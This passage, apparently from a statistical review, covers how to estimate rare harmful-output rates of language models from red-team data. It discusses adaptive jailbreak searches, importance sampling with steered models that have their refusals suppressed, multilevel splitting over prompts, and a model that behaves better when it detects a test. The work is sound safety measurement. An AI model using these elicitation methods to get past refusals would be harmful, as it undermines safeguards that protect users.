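Failures can also bunch together after release, for example when users copy a successful jailbreak or retry it. The *extremal index*, written $\vartheta$ here, measures this. Divide a long sequence of outputs into blocks, and take the probability that a block contains an exceedance, divided by the expected number of exceedances in it. As the threshold rises and the blocks lengthen, this ratio approaches $\vartheta$, which lies between 0 and 1. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) explains the usual interpretation as one divided by the average bunch size, so if extremes come in threes, $\vartheta = 1/3$. (There are exceptions, which Abadi, Freitas and Freitas (2018), in *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index*, construct.)

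For rare failures, the bunches arrive approximately as a Poisson process, as Robert (2008), in *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values*, describes. With failure rate $p$ and $N$ outputs, the expected number of bunches is $\vartheta N p$, and so

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) \approx 1 - e^{-\vartheta N p}$$

Take 100,000 outputs at a rate of 2 in 100,000. The expected number of failures is two in every row below.

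| Average bunch size | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 49% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 18% | 11 |

When failures cluster among variants of the same prompt, a test is more likely to find none even if the model is no safer, so the zero-failure bound of 3 in 10,000 is too low. Replacing 10,000 outputs with the 926 effective ones raises the bound to 32 in 10,000. Kaur calls this a rough heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure probability. If the correlation is also 0.2 for severe failures, the probability that a template with 50 variants has no failures is about $1-10.9p$, and solving $(1-10.9p)^{200} = 0.05$ gives a bound of about 14 in 10,000.

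In this model, a template with any failures has 4.6 failures on average. The design effect of 10.8 is higher because it gives more weight to large bunches, so a developer shouldn't use its inverse as the extremal index. The bunching in a test also doesn't carry over to deployment, because it depends on how many variants the testers wrote. Real traffic would be a better source. A developer could count bunches of moderately bad outputs there and check whether their average size changes as the threshold rises.

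## What happens when testers search for high scores?

Most red-teamers try a prompt, look at the score and choose the next prompt accordingly, rather than sampling at random. This *adaptive collection* is a good way to find failures, but the share of high scores in the test no longer estimates the share in deployment.

Test results can help estimate either the failure rate in ordinary use or the *search success rate*, but the two require different data. The search success rate is the probability that an adversary with a stated method and budget gets at least one severe failure. A model that fails on one prompt in a million has a very low failure rate, but its search success rate is high if adversaries can find that prompt quickly.

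Suppose a log contains 10,000 scores and eight severe failures. If the prompts were a random sample of real traffic, the estimated failure rate is 8 in 10,000. If one tester spent a week refining a single idea, the eight failures count as one successful search and provide almost no information about ordinary users. Nobody can tell which number to report without a record of how the tester chose the prompts.

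### Keeping the best of 20

Some kinds of selection are easy to undo. Suppose a program draws 20 independent prompts from the distribution of interest, scores one output for each, and keeps only the highest score. The kept score is at most $y$ only if all 20 scores are, so

$$P(Y_{\max} \le y) = P(Y \le y)^{20} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q_{\max}(\tau) = Q\bigl(\tau^{1/20}\bigr)$$

Since $0.95^{1/20} = 0.9974$, the 95th percentile of the kept scores is the 99.74th percentile of single tries. In the running example, this raises the apparent 95th percentile from 2 to 8.8. Even the median kept score is the 96.6th percentile of single tries.

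The failure rate changes in the same way. At a rate of 2 in 100,000 per output, the share of kept scores that are severe failures is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00002)^{20} \approx 0.0004$$

or about 4 in 10,000. A developer who took this for the rate per output would expect 20,000 severe failures in 50 million outputs instead of 1,000. The correction is

$$\hat p = 1 - (1 - \hat p_{\max})^{1/20}$$

which turns 4 in 10,000 back into 2 in 100,000. The uncorrected figure is still useful, because it is the search success rate of an adversary who makes 20 random tries.

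When testers keep only the highest score from each batch of 20 tries, a composite fit needs only to have its quantile levels relabeled. If the tries in each batch have the same features, fitting the kept scores at levels from 0.95 to 0.99 estimates the single-try quantiles from 0.9974 to 0.9995. Keeping only the highest scores loses little information about the tail. If none of 10,000 kept scores is a severe failure, then none of the 200,000 outputs was, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5 in 100,000.

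The correction goes wrong when all 20 tries use the same prompt and elicitation probabilities differ between prompts, as they do in the beta model of Feng and colleagues. Model A, for example, fails half the time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. Twenty tries on a bad prompt almost always produce a failure, so 1 in 1,000 of the kept scores is a severe failure. The correction turns this into 5 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. For Model B, which fails equally often on every prompt, the correction is exact. With repeated prompts, the corrected rate is never too high on average, because $1-(1-p)^{20}$ is a concave function of $p$, but underestimates are the more dangerous error. Recording how many of the 20 outputs failed, rather than only the worst score, avoids the problem.

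### Searches that follow high scores

A search that refines whatever scored well is much harder to correct for. Suppose medical prompts and legal prompts each make up 1% of traffic and cause a severe failure once in 1,000 outputs, while other prompts never do. The failure rate across all traffic is then 2 in 100,000. A search that gets a bad medical answer early might spend 8,000 of its 10,000 outputs on medical prompts. It would find about eight severe failures, and the raw rate of 8 in 10,000 would be 40 times too high.

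If the same search never tries a legal prompt, even a perfect adjustment for the excess of medical prompts gives an estimate of only 1 in 100,000, half the true rate. A search could also miss every severe failure if it settles on a topic that often produces moderately bad answers but never severe ones.

Statisticians study such problems as multi-armed bandits, in which an experimenter repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and observes a random result. In red-teaming, an arm could be a prompt template and the result could be whether the output's score exceeds a threshold. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) show in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that adaptive sampling, adaptive stopping and adaptive choosing each bias an arm's average result, but not all in the same direction.

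Going back to the arms that did well biases the arms' averages downward. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that an arm with a lucky start gets more trials, which pull its average back towards the truth, while an arm with an unlucky start gets no more trials and its average stays low. Suppose a tester tries each template once and tries it again only if the first output was bad. If the true rate is 10%, the template's average stays at zero 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the second try brings the expected average to 55%. The overall expected average is therefore 5.5%, about half the true rate. Dividing all bad outputs by all outputs would recover 10% if every template had the same rate, but when rates differ, this gives more weight to templates with higher rates. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) studies the size of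 the downward bias for a broad class of bandit algorithms.

Stopping at the first success has the opposite effect. It is common in practice, since *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes red-team exercises as ending as soon as harmful content appears. If a tester stops at the first failure, after $N$ independent tries, and reports $1/N$ as the rate, Shin and colleagues' formula gives

$$E\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \frac{p\,\log(1/p)}{1-p}$$

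A true rate of 1% appears as 4.7% on average, and 2 in 100,000 appears as 22 in 100,000. Running many such searches and dividing total failures by total tries removes most of this bias. But scores in a refining search often climb gradually, so even with many searches, each would usually stop just above the success threshold, leaving few of the much worse scores that a tail fit needs.

Reporting only the highest of many results also pushes estimates up. If 200 templates have the same true rate, the highest average among them will typically be about 2.7 standard errors too high. Shin and colleagues show that when all three effects are present, the net bias can be upward or downward, so a developer can't assume that adaptive testing will produce a cautious overestimate.

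### Weighting the check loss

If the search chooses prompts at random with known probabilities, weights can undo the oversampling. Let $\pi(s)$ be the probability of prompt $s$ under the target distribution, and $q_i(s)$ the probability that the search chooses it at step $i$, given everything it has seen so far. The weighted composite fit is

$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_K,\,\beta} \; \sum_{i=1}^n w_i \sum_{k=1}^K \rho_{\tau_k}\!\left(y_i - b_k - x_i^\top\beta\right), \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(s_i)}{q_i(s_i)}$$

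To see why this works, let $g(s)$ be the expected loss for prompt $s$. The expected value of the weighted loss at step $i$ is

$$\sum_s q_i(s)\,\frac{\pi(s)}{q_i(s)}\,g(s) = \sum_s \pi(s)\,g(s)$$

which is what a random draw from the target distribution would give, whatever happened at earlier steps. The extrapolation needs the same weights. *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2021) uses a weighted version of Hill's estimator, which here would be the weighted average of the log exceedances.

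To compute the weights, the developer must know $q_i$ for every prompt in the test. A program that draws from a fixed pool can log these probabilities, but a person who thinks up a prompt can't say how likely they were to think of it. $q_i(s)$ must also be above zero for every prompt that occurs in deployment. In the example, medical prompts get a weight of 1/80, but no weight can correct for legal prompts that the search had no chance of choosing. A search that always picks the most promising prompt fails this condition at every step. The model being tested must also stay the same throughout.

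Even when these conditions hold, a few large weights can dominate the estimate. Suppose 499 of the 500 exceedances have a weight of 0.1 and the last one, from a kind of prompt that the search rarely tried, has a weight of 50. That single score accounts for half of the total weight. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) recommends checking the largest share of the total weight, together with the effective sample size,

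$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size for these 500 exceedances is about 4, so the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.25 instead of 0.022. If the other 9,500 scores all have a weight of 1, the effective size of the whole sample is about 7,700, which seems large enough. Anyone estimating a tail should therefore calculate the effective size for the exceedances alone.

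### What the theory covers

Correct weights remove the bias, but computing valid error bars requires more theory because each choice of prompt depends on earlier scores. Nobody appears to have published a theory for extrapolating to extreme quantiles from data collected this way, though several results cover part of the problem.

Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, study estimators that optimise a sum of losses, as quantile regression does. They multiply each loss by the square root of the usual importance weight, so that the variance doesn't depend on the path the search took. In their simulations, 90% confidence regions were reliable with this weighting. Without it, the regions contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and more data didn't help.

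The proof requires a loss function with three derivatives, so it doesn't apply to the check loss, which has a kink at zero. It also assumes that the selection probabilities stay above some positive minimum (0.05 in the simulations) and that the regression model is correct. For a composite fit, that would mean the slope is the same at every quantile level. If it isn't, the fitted slope depends on which prompts the search favoured.

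Later work relaxes the last assumption. *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (2025) allows the model to be incorrect. Leiner, Bibaut and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Inference for Functionals of M-Estimands*, define the target as the best fit under a fixed evaluation distribution, which suits a developer with a deployment mix in mind. But their theory still requires a twice-differentiable loss.

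Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, cover quantiles. They require the loss to be convex and not too steep. Its average must be smooth, but the loss itself need not be. The composite check loss appears to meet these conditions when the scores have a positive density at each fitted quantile. However, their general formula for the error bars uses second derivatives, so a quantile needs a separate estimate of the density at that point. The theory also holds the quantile level fixed as the sample grows. Their example is the 95th percentile of crop yields, and the proof does not extend to a quantile with no observations above it.

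The closest result for extreme levels comes from a wage study by Wang, Cai and colleagues, which used a weighted check loss at intermediate levels and then extrapolated with a power law. The weights correct for differences between people who did and didn't go to college. The theory assumes a random sample of people, not one that depends on earlier outcomes. In the study's simulations, a single tail index estimated from all the weighted scores usually worked better than a separate estimate for each set of features, except with one or two features and a very large sample.

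A different approach puts a confidence band around the whole distribution. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) gives weighted bands that hold for all quantiles at once and remain valid whenever the tester stops. *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) allows each observation to depend on the past in any way, and its weighted version puts no limit on the size of the weights.

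These bands don't extrapolate, and they are wide in the tail. With 10,000 independent scores and the tuning constant $\lambda$ set to 1, the unweighted band of Hultberg and colleagues typically allows up to 32 in 10,000 outputs to score above the highest score so far, about ten times the zero-failure bound. This limit rises with each new record score, so a search whose scores keep climbing widens the band in the tail, where the developer needs it. With 500 new records among the 10,000 scores, the limit would be about 13%.

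### What an unsuccessful search can show

Kaur compares an unsafe model with failure rate $p$ to an acceptable one with half that rate. A run of $n$ independent outputs without a failure is about $e^{np/2}$ times as likely under the acceptable model as under the unsafe one. When $p$ is 1%, this ratio reaches ten at 458 prompts, and a common benchmark has 520. When $p$ is 1 in 10,000, reaching the same ratio takes about 46,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit has 2,100.

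The same calculation works for an adaptive search if the whole campaign counts as one trial. Let $s_1$ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against the unsafe model and $s_0$ the probability that it succeeds against the acceptable one. After $n$ independent campaigns without a success, the odds in favour of the acceptable model grow by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-s_0}{1-s_1}\right)^n$$

With $s_1 = 0.9$ and $s_0 = 0.1$, one unsuccessful campaign gives a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match that if the unsafe model failed once in 1,000 outputs. But with $s_1 = 0.9$ and $s_0 = 0.85$, five unsuccessful campaigns together give a factor of only 7.6. If the two probabilities are equal, the result is not evidence either way, however skilled the attackers are. A high attack success rate is therefore a poor measure of a red-team method unless the method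 also fails against safe models.

A tester who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has completed one trial, and Kaur warns that counting the prompts as 100 trials is the most likely way to misuse the formula. A new trial requires starting again with a different tester or random seed. Estimating $s_1$ also requires a reference model known to have the fault, and developers almost never report the success rate against such a model. If the model under test behaves better because it detects the test, the success rate against the reference model will overstate how informative the search is.

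Campaigns take substantial resources, so testers can usually run only a few, and a direct estimate of the search success rate is rough. Five unsuccessful campaigns give a 95% upper bound of 45% on that rate, and lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 unsuccessful campaigns. This bound does not apply to the failure rate in ordinary use. Kaur's limit for rare failures assumes roughly independent trials, and the paper leaves open whether adaptive testing could need fewer trials than the formula implies.

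### Designs that keep the rate estimable

The simplest solution is to draw a random sample alongside the search and fit the tail only to that sample. If the developer in the running example devoted half of the 10,000 outputs to the search, the random half would contain about 250 exceedances. The 95% interval for the failure rate would be 8 to 53 in a million, instead of 10 to 40. That loss of precision seems worth accepting, because the search might find a failure the random sample would miss.

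Testers can still use the search results in the estimate. For each weakness they find, they can measure its share of real traffic and its failure rate separately, as they would for a suspected cue. They should measure the failure rate on fresh prompts, because the scores that led them to the weakness are probably too high.

Mixing random prompts into the search makes better use of the data if the prompts come from a fixed pool. At each step, the program draws from the target distribution with probability 0.1 and otherwise follows the search. Then $q_i(s)$ is at least $0.1\,\pi(s)$, so every prompt in the pool can be selected and no weight can exceed 10. The variance of the weighted share of severe failures is at most about $10p/n$. In the worst case, 10,000 outputs are therefore about as informative as the 1,000 random ones among them, and they are more informative if the search favors prompts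 that produce severe failures.

Kluger and Bates offer another design, for cases where good grading is the main expense. Here, the developer would score a large random sample of outputs with a cheap classifier, then send some of them to expert graders in several waves. The developer would use early grades to choose later outputs, for example by favoring those near the quantile of interest. The estimate is the quantile of all the classifier scores plus a correction. To get the correction, the developer takes the weighted quantile of the expert scores and subtracts the weighted quantile of the classifier scores for the same outputs. The prompts stay random, so the search affects only which outputs the experts see. But every output must have a minimum chance of selection that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. With a minimum of 1% in a single wave, a million outputs would require at least 10,000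 expert grades on average.

If the budget only allows a search, testers should fix its length in advance and continue after the first success. They should log every prompt in order, including unsuccessful ones, the number of tries, and the rule for choosing the next prompt. Testers can't estimate a failure rate from this log if the selection probabilities are unknown, but they can estimate how often the search succeeds by repeating the whole search from the start.

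## Which methods estimate rare failures without extrapolating so far?

Weights can correct for a search that oversampled bad prompts. A developer can also oversample failures on purpose, by drawing answers from a version of the model that fails often and weighting them to correct for the difference. This technique, *importance sampling*, can measure failure rates far below one divided by the number of outputs without assuming a formula for the tail. It usually requires more access to the model than composite quantile regression, which needs only scores.

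### Importance sampling

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request once in 10,000 tries. Most of the harmful answers open with a disclaimer, and the rest are blunt. The developer also has an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers half the time.

| Answer | Original model | Unsafe version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a disclaimer | 9 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.0009 |
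| Harmful, blunt | 1 in 100,000 | 40% | 0.000025 |

The weight is the probability under the original model divided by the probability under the unsafe version. If the developer samples 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful with a disclaimer and 200 will be blunt, so the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{50 \times 0.0009 + 200 \times 0.000025}{500} = 0.0001$$

The standard error is about 12% of the rate. Getting the same precision by counting failures in the original model would take about 700,000 outputs.

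Now suppose the unsafe version is blunt half the time and adds a disclaimer to only one answer in 10,000. The estimate is still right on average, but in 95% of samples of 500, no disclaimer appears and the estimate is about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. The standard error in those samples is under 5% of the estimate, so nothing looks wrong. In most of the other samples, a single answer with a weight of 0.9 raises the estimate to about 18 times the true rate.

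Long answers make this worse, because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the logarithms of these ratios are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the log weight of a 400-token answer has a standard deviation of 2, and the number of harmful samples needed for a given precision rises by a factor of about $e^4 \approx 55$. For 1,600 tokens, the factor is about 9 million.

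Angell and colleagues build their unsafe versions by steering, which shifts a model's internal activations in a direction associated with the unwanted behaviour. To keep the weights from becoming extreme, one method mixes the steered model's next-token probabilities with the original's. Another uses the steered model only for the first part of an answer and the original for the rest, so every later token has a ratio of exactly 1. They choose the settings on a tenth of the requests, then apply them to all requests.

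They compared 1,000 weighted samples with 10,000 direct samples for each of 313 harmful requests, on five open-weight models. For most requests the two estimates were close. They report that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts on two models, and its advantage was larger where the behaviour was rarer.

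The comparison provides little evidence about rates below 1 in 10,000, because it leaves out requests with no harmful answers among the 10,000 direct samples. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would be included only about 10% of the time, and its direct estimate would then be at least ten times too high. Some of the weighted estimates are much lower still, and Phi-4's estimate for one request was 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by sampling.

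A reworded version of that request had an estimated rate of 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher, so an accurate estimate for one prompt doesn't give the failure rate over all prompts. Angell and colleagues also note that the method needs access to the model's weights, that the unsafe version must be able to produce every answer the original can, and that the grader makes mistakes. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a true rate of 1 in 100,000 will look like 11 in 100,000, however good the sampler is.

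### How good does the unsafe version have to be?

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *PosteriorBench*. They had a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, answer each of 20 prompts 50 million times, and used exact text rules to find seven behaviours, such as swearing or mentioning ChatGPT. This gave them 21 tasks with known rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They then built samplers that produce each behaviour more often and estimated its rate from 960 weighted answers.

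The two best samplers based on written instructions were typically off by a factor of 20 to 90. The most accurate sampler, a copy of the model fine-tuned on real examples of the behaviour, was off by a factor of about four, or just over three when combined with the original model. Building it took around four million model runs, mostly to find examples. At that budget, the median task had 1,221 examples, and counting them would have given the rate to within about 3%, so the sampler wasn't worth building to estimate these particular rates.

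Steering reached a 10% success rate on 12 of the 21 tasks. It always worked for swearing and Chinese characters and always failed for mentions of ChatGPT, regardless of how rare the behaviour was. This dependence on the type of behaviour may explain why Angell and colleagues got better results, since they steered mostly against refusal, which earlier research had tied to a single direction in the activations. Developers can't assume steering will work for any given kind of failure.

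Xun and colleagues also say that an accurate estimate takes about $e^D/h$ draws, where $h$ is the share of the sampler's answers that show the behaviour. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly those answers cover the original model's failures. With fewer draws, the estimate is likely to be too low. On one swearing task, $D$ was 3.1 for the fine-tuned sampler and 25.1 for a sampler based on instructions. If $h$ were 20% for both, the first would need about 110 draws and the second about 400 billion.

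### Steering an answer while the model writes it

Another approach adjusts the probabilities token by token. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Sure" once in 1,000 tries, and 1% of those answers are harmful, compared with one in a million of the others. The overall rate is 1.1 in 100,000, and 91% of harmful answers start with "Sure". A sampler based on these figures would start with "Sure" 91% of the time, then choose each later token as often as it comes next in harmful answers that begin the same way.

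*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applies twisted sequential Monte Carlo to language models. The method learns an approximation to these chances, called a twist function. It generates many answers in parallel, copies the promising beginnings, drops the others and tracks the weights. With an exact twist function, it would generate only failures, each in its correct proportion.

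The twist function is hard to learn when failures are rare, because the training samples rarely contain one. In August 2026, Liu, Wu and colleagues proposed an adaptive multilevel version that trains the twist function on samples with progressively higher classifier scores. Xun and colleagues left this version out of their benchmark because it needs a graded score and their tasks have only yes-or-no outcomes. They tested the original way of learning a twist function, which did no better than fine-tuning with the same amount of compute.

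Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a graded score directly. If $s(x)$ is the score of answer $x$, they sample from

$$p_\lambda(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\lambda s(x)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, scoring ten points higher makes an answer about 150 times as likely relative to others. To sample from this tilted distribution, they cut an answer at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the result using a rule that favours higher scores. They repeat this for several values of $\lambda$ and combine all the samples, weighting them to undo the tilt.

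The result is a curve of the score's whole distribution, which is what a quantile fit tries to estimate. However, their demonstration uses an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and the rare event is an unusually hard-to-read story. They compared the result with 4.2 million direct samples, enough to check rates down to about one in a million. The curves took around a billion generated tokens and mostly describe continuations of a single opening.

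### Multilevel splitting

Splitting also climbs towards severe failures through moderately bad ones, usually by changing the prompts. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. For thresholds $u_1 < \dots < u_m = c$,

$$P(Y \ge c) = P(Y \ge u_1)\,\prod_{j=2}^{m} P(Y \ge u_j \mid Y \ge u_{j-1})$$

Five factors of 0.1 give $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. A typical procedure is:

1. Score the outputs for 1,000 random prompts, and set the first threshold at the score that the top 100 reach.
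2. Make small random changes to those 100 prompts until there are 1,000 again. Accept a change only if the new output also reaches the threshold, and choose the changes so that they preserve the original distribution of prompts above it.
3. Set the next threshold at the top 100 of the new scores, and repeat until the threshold reaches the critical level.

This takes 4,600 outputs for a rate of 1 in 100,000, and 900 more for each further tenfold drop in the rate. If the samples at each level were independent, the relative standard error would be $\sqrt{5 \times 0.9/100} \approx 21\%$. Counting failures directly would take over two million outputs to reach the same error. The real error is larger because many of the new prompts descend from the same survivor.

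Eshra and colleagues use this procedure in a framework called RARETRAP. To make a prompt, they draw 200 random numbers and convert them into 40 tokens, using the token representations of a second, often smaller model. A small change to the numbers changes the prompt slightly. They count a reply as severe if it reaches 20,000 tokens or is almost entirely repetition. The method requires only the tested model's replies.

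They tested 40 combinations of model, prompt generator and behaviour, using ten open-weight models. The procedure reached the severe level every time, in at most 3,700 outputs. The estimates ranged from 4 in 10,000 to 100%, and in 16 combinations the failure was so common that 200 random prompts were enough. They also tested two proprietary models through an interface that returns only replies. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, they estimated a rate of 3 in 10,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting and 1.3% for GPT-5.4. The estimate sometimes depended heavily on the prompt generator. For one Nemotron model, the rate of overlong answers was 55% with one generator and 0.9% with another.

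Eshra and colleagues also sampled directly for four combinations, and the average of five splitting runs fell within the 95% interval in all four. The method can also estimate probabilities lower than those, but they make no claims about its accuracy there.

They also warn that tied scores can bias the result. Suppose 150 of 1,000 outputs reach the first threshold because many have exactly the same score. The true share is 0.15, but the procedure records 0.1. If this happened at four levels in a row, the estimate would be about a fifth of the true value. Using the actual share at each level would correct this bias, but it would not help much with whole-number grades from 1 to 5, which allow very few thresholds.

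Splitting replaces the assumption of a tail formula with the assumption that small changes can lead from moderately bad outputs to severe ones. In the earlier example, where one prompt in 10,000 contains a hidden trigger and the true rate is 12 in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the first 1,000 prompts would contain the trigger. Unless a later change added it, the estimate would still be around 2 in 100,000. If the first 1,000 prompts did include the trigger, the estimate would be around 1 in 1,000, about eight times too high. Running the procedure several times would at least show that the estimate was unstable.

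### Checks down to one in a billion

The comparisons with direct sampling that reach the lowest probabilities come from an artificial problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) estimates how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top prediction. It uses transformers with one, two and four layers, which are small enough to run on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight input distributions. Even in a sample that large, an output with a true rate of one in a billion would appear only about four times, so the lowest "true" rates are imprecise.

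One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the token and reweights them. *Low probability estimation in language models*, a summary of the work, describes two versions, one guided by gradients and one by a random walk. The other group extrapolates from the model's internal activations. Its main method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into a part along a direction that matters for the token and a remainder. It then pairs every such part with every remainder, so 10,000 samples give 100 million combinations, and counts how many would produce the token. This is valid only if the two parts are independent.

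Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling worked best. But their error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates using known true rates, which a developer wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used an error measure that allows estimates of zero. For rates from one in a billion to one in 100,000, the search methods often found no inputs that produced the token, so they estimated the rate as zero. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate rates, especially for the rarest tokens.

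Parulekar and Liu's method applies splitting to the activations. It was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. Splitting generally did better when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, while quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates counted for much more. The splitting method also needs a formula for how the activations are distributed. Some of its worst underestimates came from a poor fit in the tail, which is also a weakness of quantile fits.

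In the reliability study mentioned at the start, Kim and colleagues look for rare wrong answers on school-maths benchmarks where models get nearly every question right. Maths answers are easy to mark, which removes most grading error.

### Extrapolating between two models

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, do extrapolate, but between models instead of between scores. They combine the next-token scores (logits) of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy whose refusals have been removed:

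$$\ell_\alpha = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{unsafe}}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the mixture is the original model. The method measures how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is common. Below 50%, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises, so the method extends that line to $\alpha = 1$ to estimate the original model's rate.

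For example, if the rate is 30% at $\alpha = 0.5$, 6% at 0.6 and 1.2% at 0.7, it falls by a factor of five at each step. Three more steps give about 1 in 10,000. That is a 125-fold extrapolation from the last measured rate, compared with 2,500-fold in the running example.

The method was tested on standard harmful requests that Qwen had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to identify which of them would succeed at least once in 100,000 tries. The method did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs, and it did better than importance sampling.

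This shows that the line ranks requests well, but not that the estimated rates are right, since multiplying every estimate by ten would leave the ranking unchanged. The fitting rule may also push estimates up, because it stops at the first value of $\alpha$ with no compliant answers. With 100 tries per value, a true rate of 0.5% is either left out of the fit or recorded as 1% or more. The importance-sampling baseline was fairly weak, since it sampled whole answers from the unsafe copy without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use.

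### How the methods compare

| Method | Access needed | Samples | Main assumption | Lowest rate checked by direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite quantile regression with a tail formula | Scores only | 10,000 in the running example | The formula holds up to the critical level | None for language models |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | 500 to 1,000 per prompt, plus tuning | The unsafe version covers every important kind of failure | About 1 in 10,000 |
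| The same idea in PosteriorBench | Model weights for most versions | 960 per task, plus up to millions to build the sampler | The same | About 1 in 100,000, often with large errors |
| Tilted sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Ability to restart an answer midway | About a billion tokens | The random rewrites explore all relevant answers | About 1 in a million |
| Splitting on prompts (RARETRAP) | Replies only | 200 to 3,700 | Small changes lead from bad to severe | Probably a few in 10,000 |
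| Splitting on activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Internal activations | Simulated activations, no full answers | The fitted activation distribution is right in the tail | About 1 in a billion, for single tokens |
| Interpolated models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Next-token scores of two models | Up to 100 per mixture | The log rate follows a straight line | 1 in 100,000, as a yes or no |

Most of these methods need access that an outside evaluator lacks. A developer has that access and usually also has less safety-trained versions of the same model, as Pernice and Aranguri point out. An evaluator who sees only replies can use splitting or a quantile fit. Splitting requires new outputs at each step, while a quantile fit can use existing scores.

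The methods also measure different things. Angell, Dorman and Pernice and their colleagues estimate the failure probability of a given prompt, so estimating a population rate requires averaging over many prompts. Model A's failures all come from one prompt in 1,000, so a random set of 300 prompts will miss the problem 74% of the time, however precisely the developer measures each prompt. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating users to generate realistic prompts. Xun and colleagues point out that importance sampling can then cover prompts and answers together.

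### Using a sampled estimate to check a quantile fit

A developer can combine sampling and extrapolation. A sampled estimate at a moderately rare level can test the fitted tail beyond the observed scores and shorten the extrapolation. No study appears to have tried this combination on red-team scores, so what follows is inference.

In the running example, the power law and the log-normal curve are hard to tell apart with 10,000 outputs. But the power law predicts that about 100 in a million outputs will score above 45, while the log-normal predicts about 9 in a million. An estimate of that rate accurate to within a factor of two would show which prediction is closer.

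The sampled estimate can also serve as an anchor. If $\hat p_0$ is the estimated rate above a score $c_0$, the power law gives

$$\hat p = \hat p_0 \left(\frac{c_0}{c}\right)^{1/\hat\xi}$$

The rate falls only fivefold between 45 and the critical level of 100. If the anchor has a relative standard error of 20% and $\xi$ is estimated from the original 500 exceedances, a change of one standard error multiplies the final rate by about 1.2 instead of 1.4.

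The gain is larger when the power law is wrong. If the scores are log-normal, the original extrapolation gives a rate of 20 in a million, when the true rate is about 0.4. Extrapolating from an accurate anchor of 9 in a million at a score of 45, but keeping $\xi = 0.5$, gives about 2 in a million. Using the anchor to re-estimate $\xi$ as well, from the drop in exceedance rate between the 99th percentile (4.47) and 45, gives $\xi = 0.33$ and a rate of 0.8 in a million, about twice the true rate.

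With a composite fit, the developer can include the anchor when estimating the tail parameters $\theta$. Let $\hat q$ be the fitted quantiles, $\hat\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, and $s_0$ the standard error of $\log \hat p_0$. Then choose $\theta$ to minimise

$$(\hat q - Q_\theta)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (\hat q - Q_\theta) + \frac{\bigl(\log \hat p_0 - \log p_\theta(c_0)\bigr)^2}{s_0^2}$$

The first term keeps the curve close to the observed quantiles and the second keeps it close to the anchor. This form assumes that the two sets of samples are independent. If the minimum is much larger than chance would explain, no curve in the family fits both, which is a reason to doubt either the formula or the anchor.

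Both sets of samples must use the same prompt distribution and the same grader, so RARETRAP's artificial prompts, for example, can't anchor a fit to real traffic. A developer could instead run the splitting on a user simulator, provided the random changes preserve the simulator's distribution of prompts.

An importance-sampling estimate far above the fitted rate is stronger evidence against the fit than one far below it. The estimate is never negative and is right on average, so it has at most a 10% chance of being ten times the true rate or more. If it is ten times the fitted rate, the fit is probably too low. If it is a tenth of the fitted rate, the tail may be lighter than the formula assumes, or the unsafe version may have missed the most common kind of failure, so the developer should try a different unsafe version before lowering the estimate.
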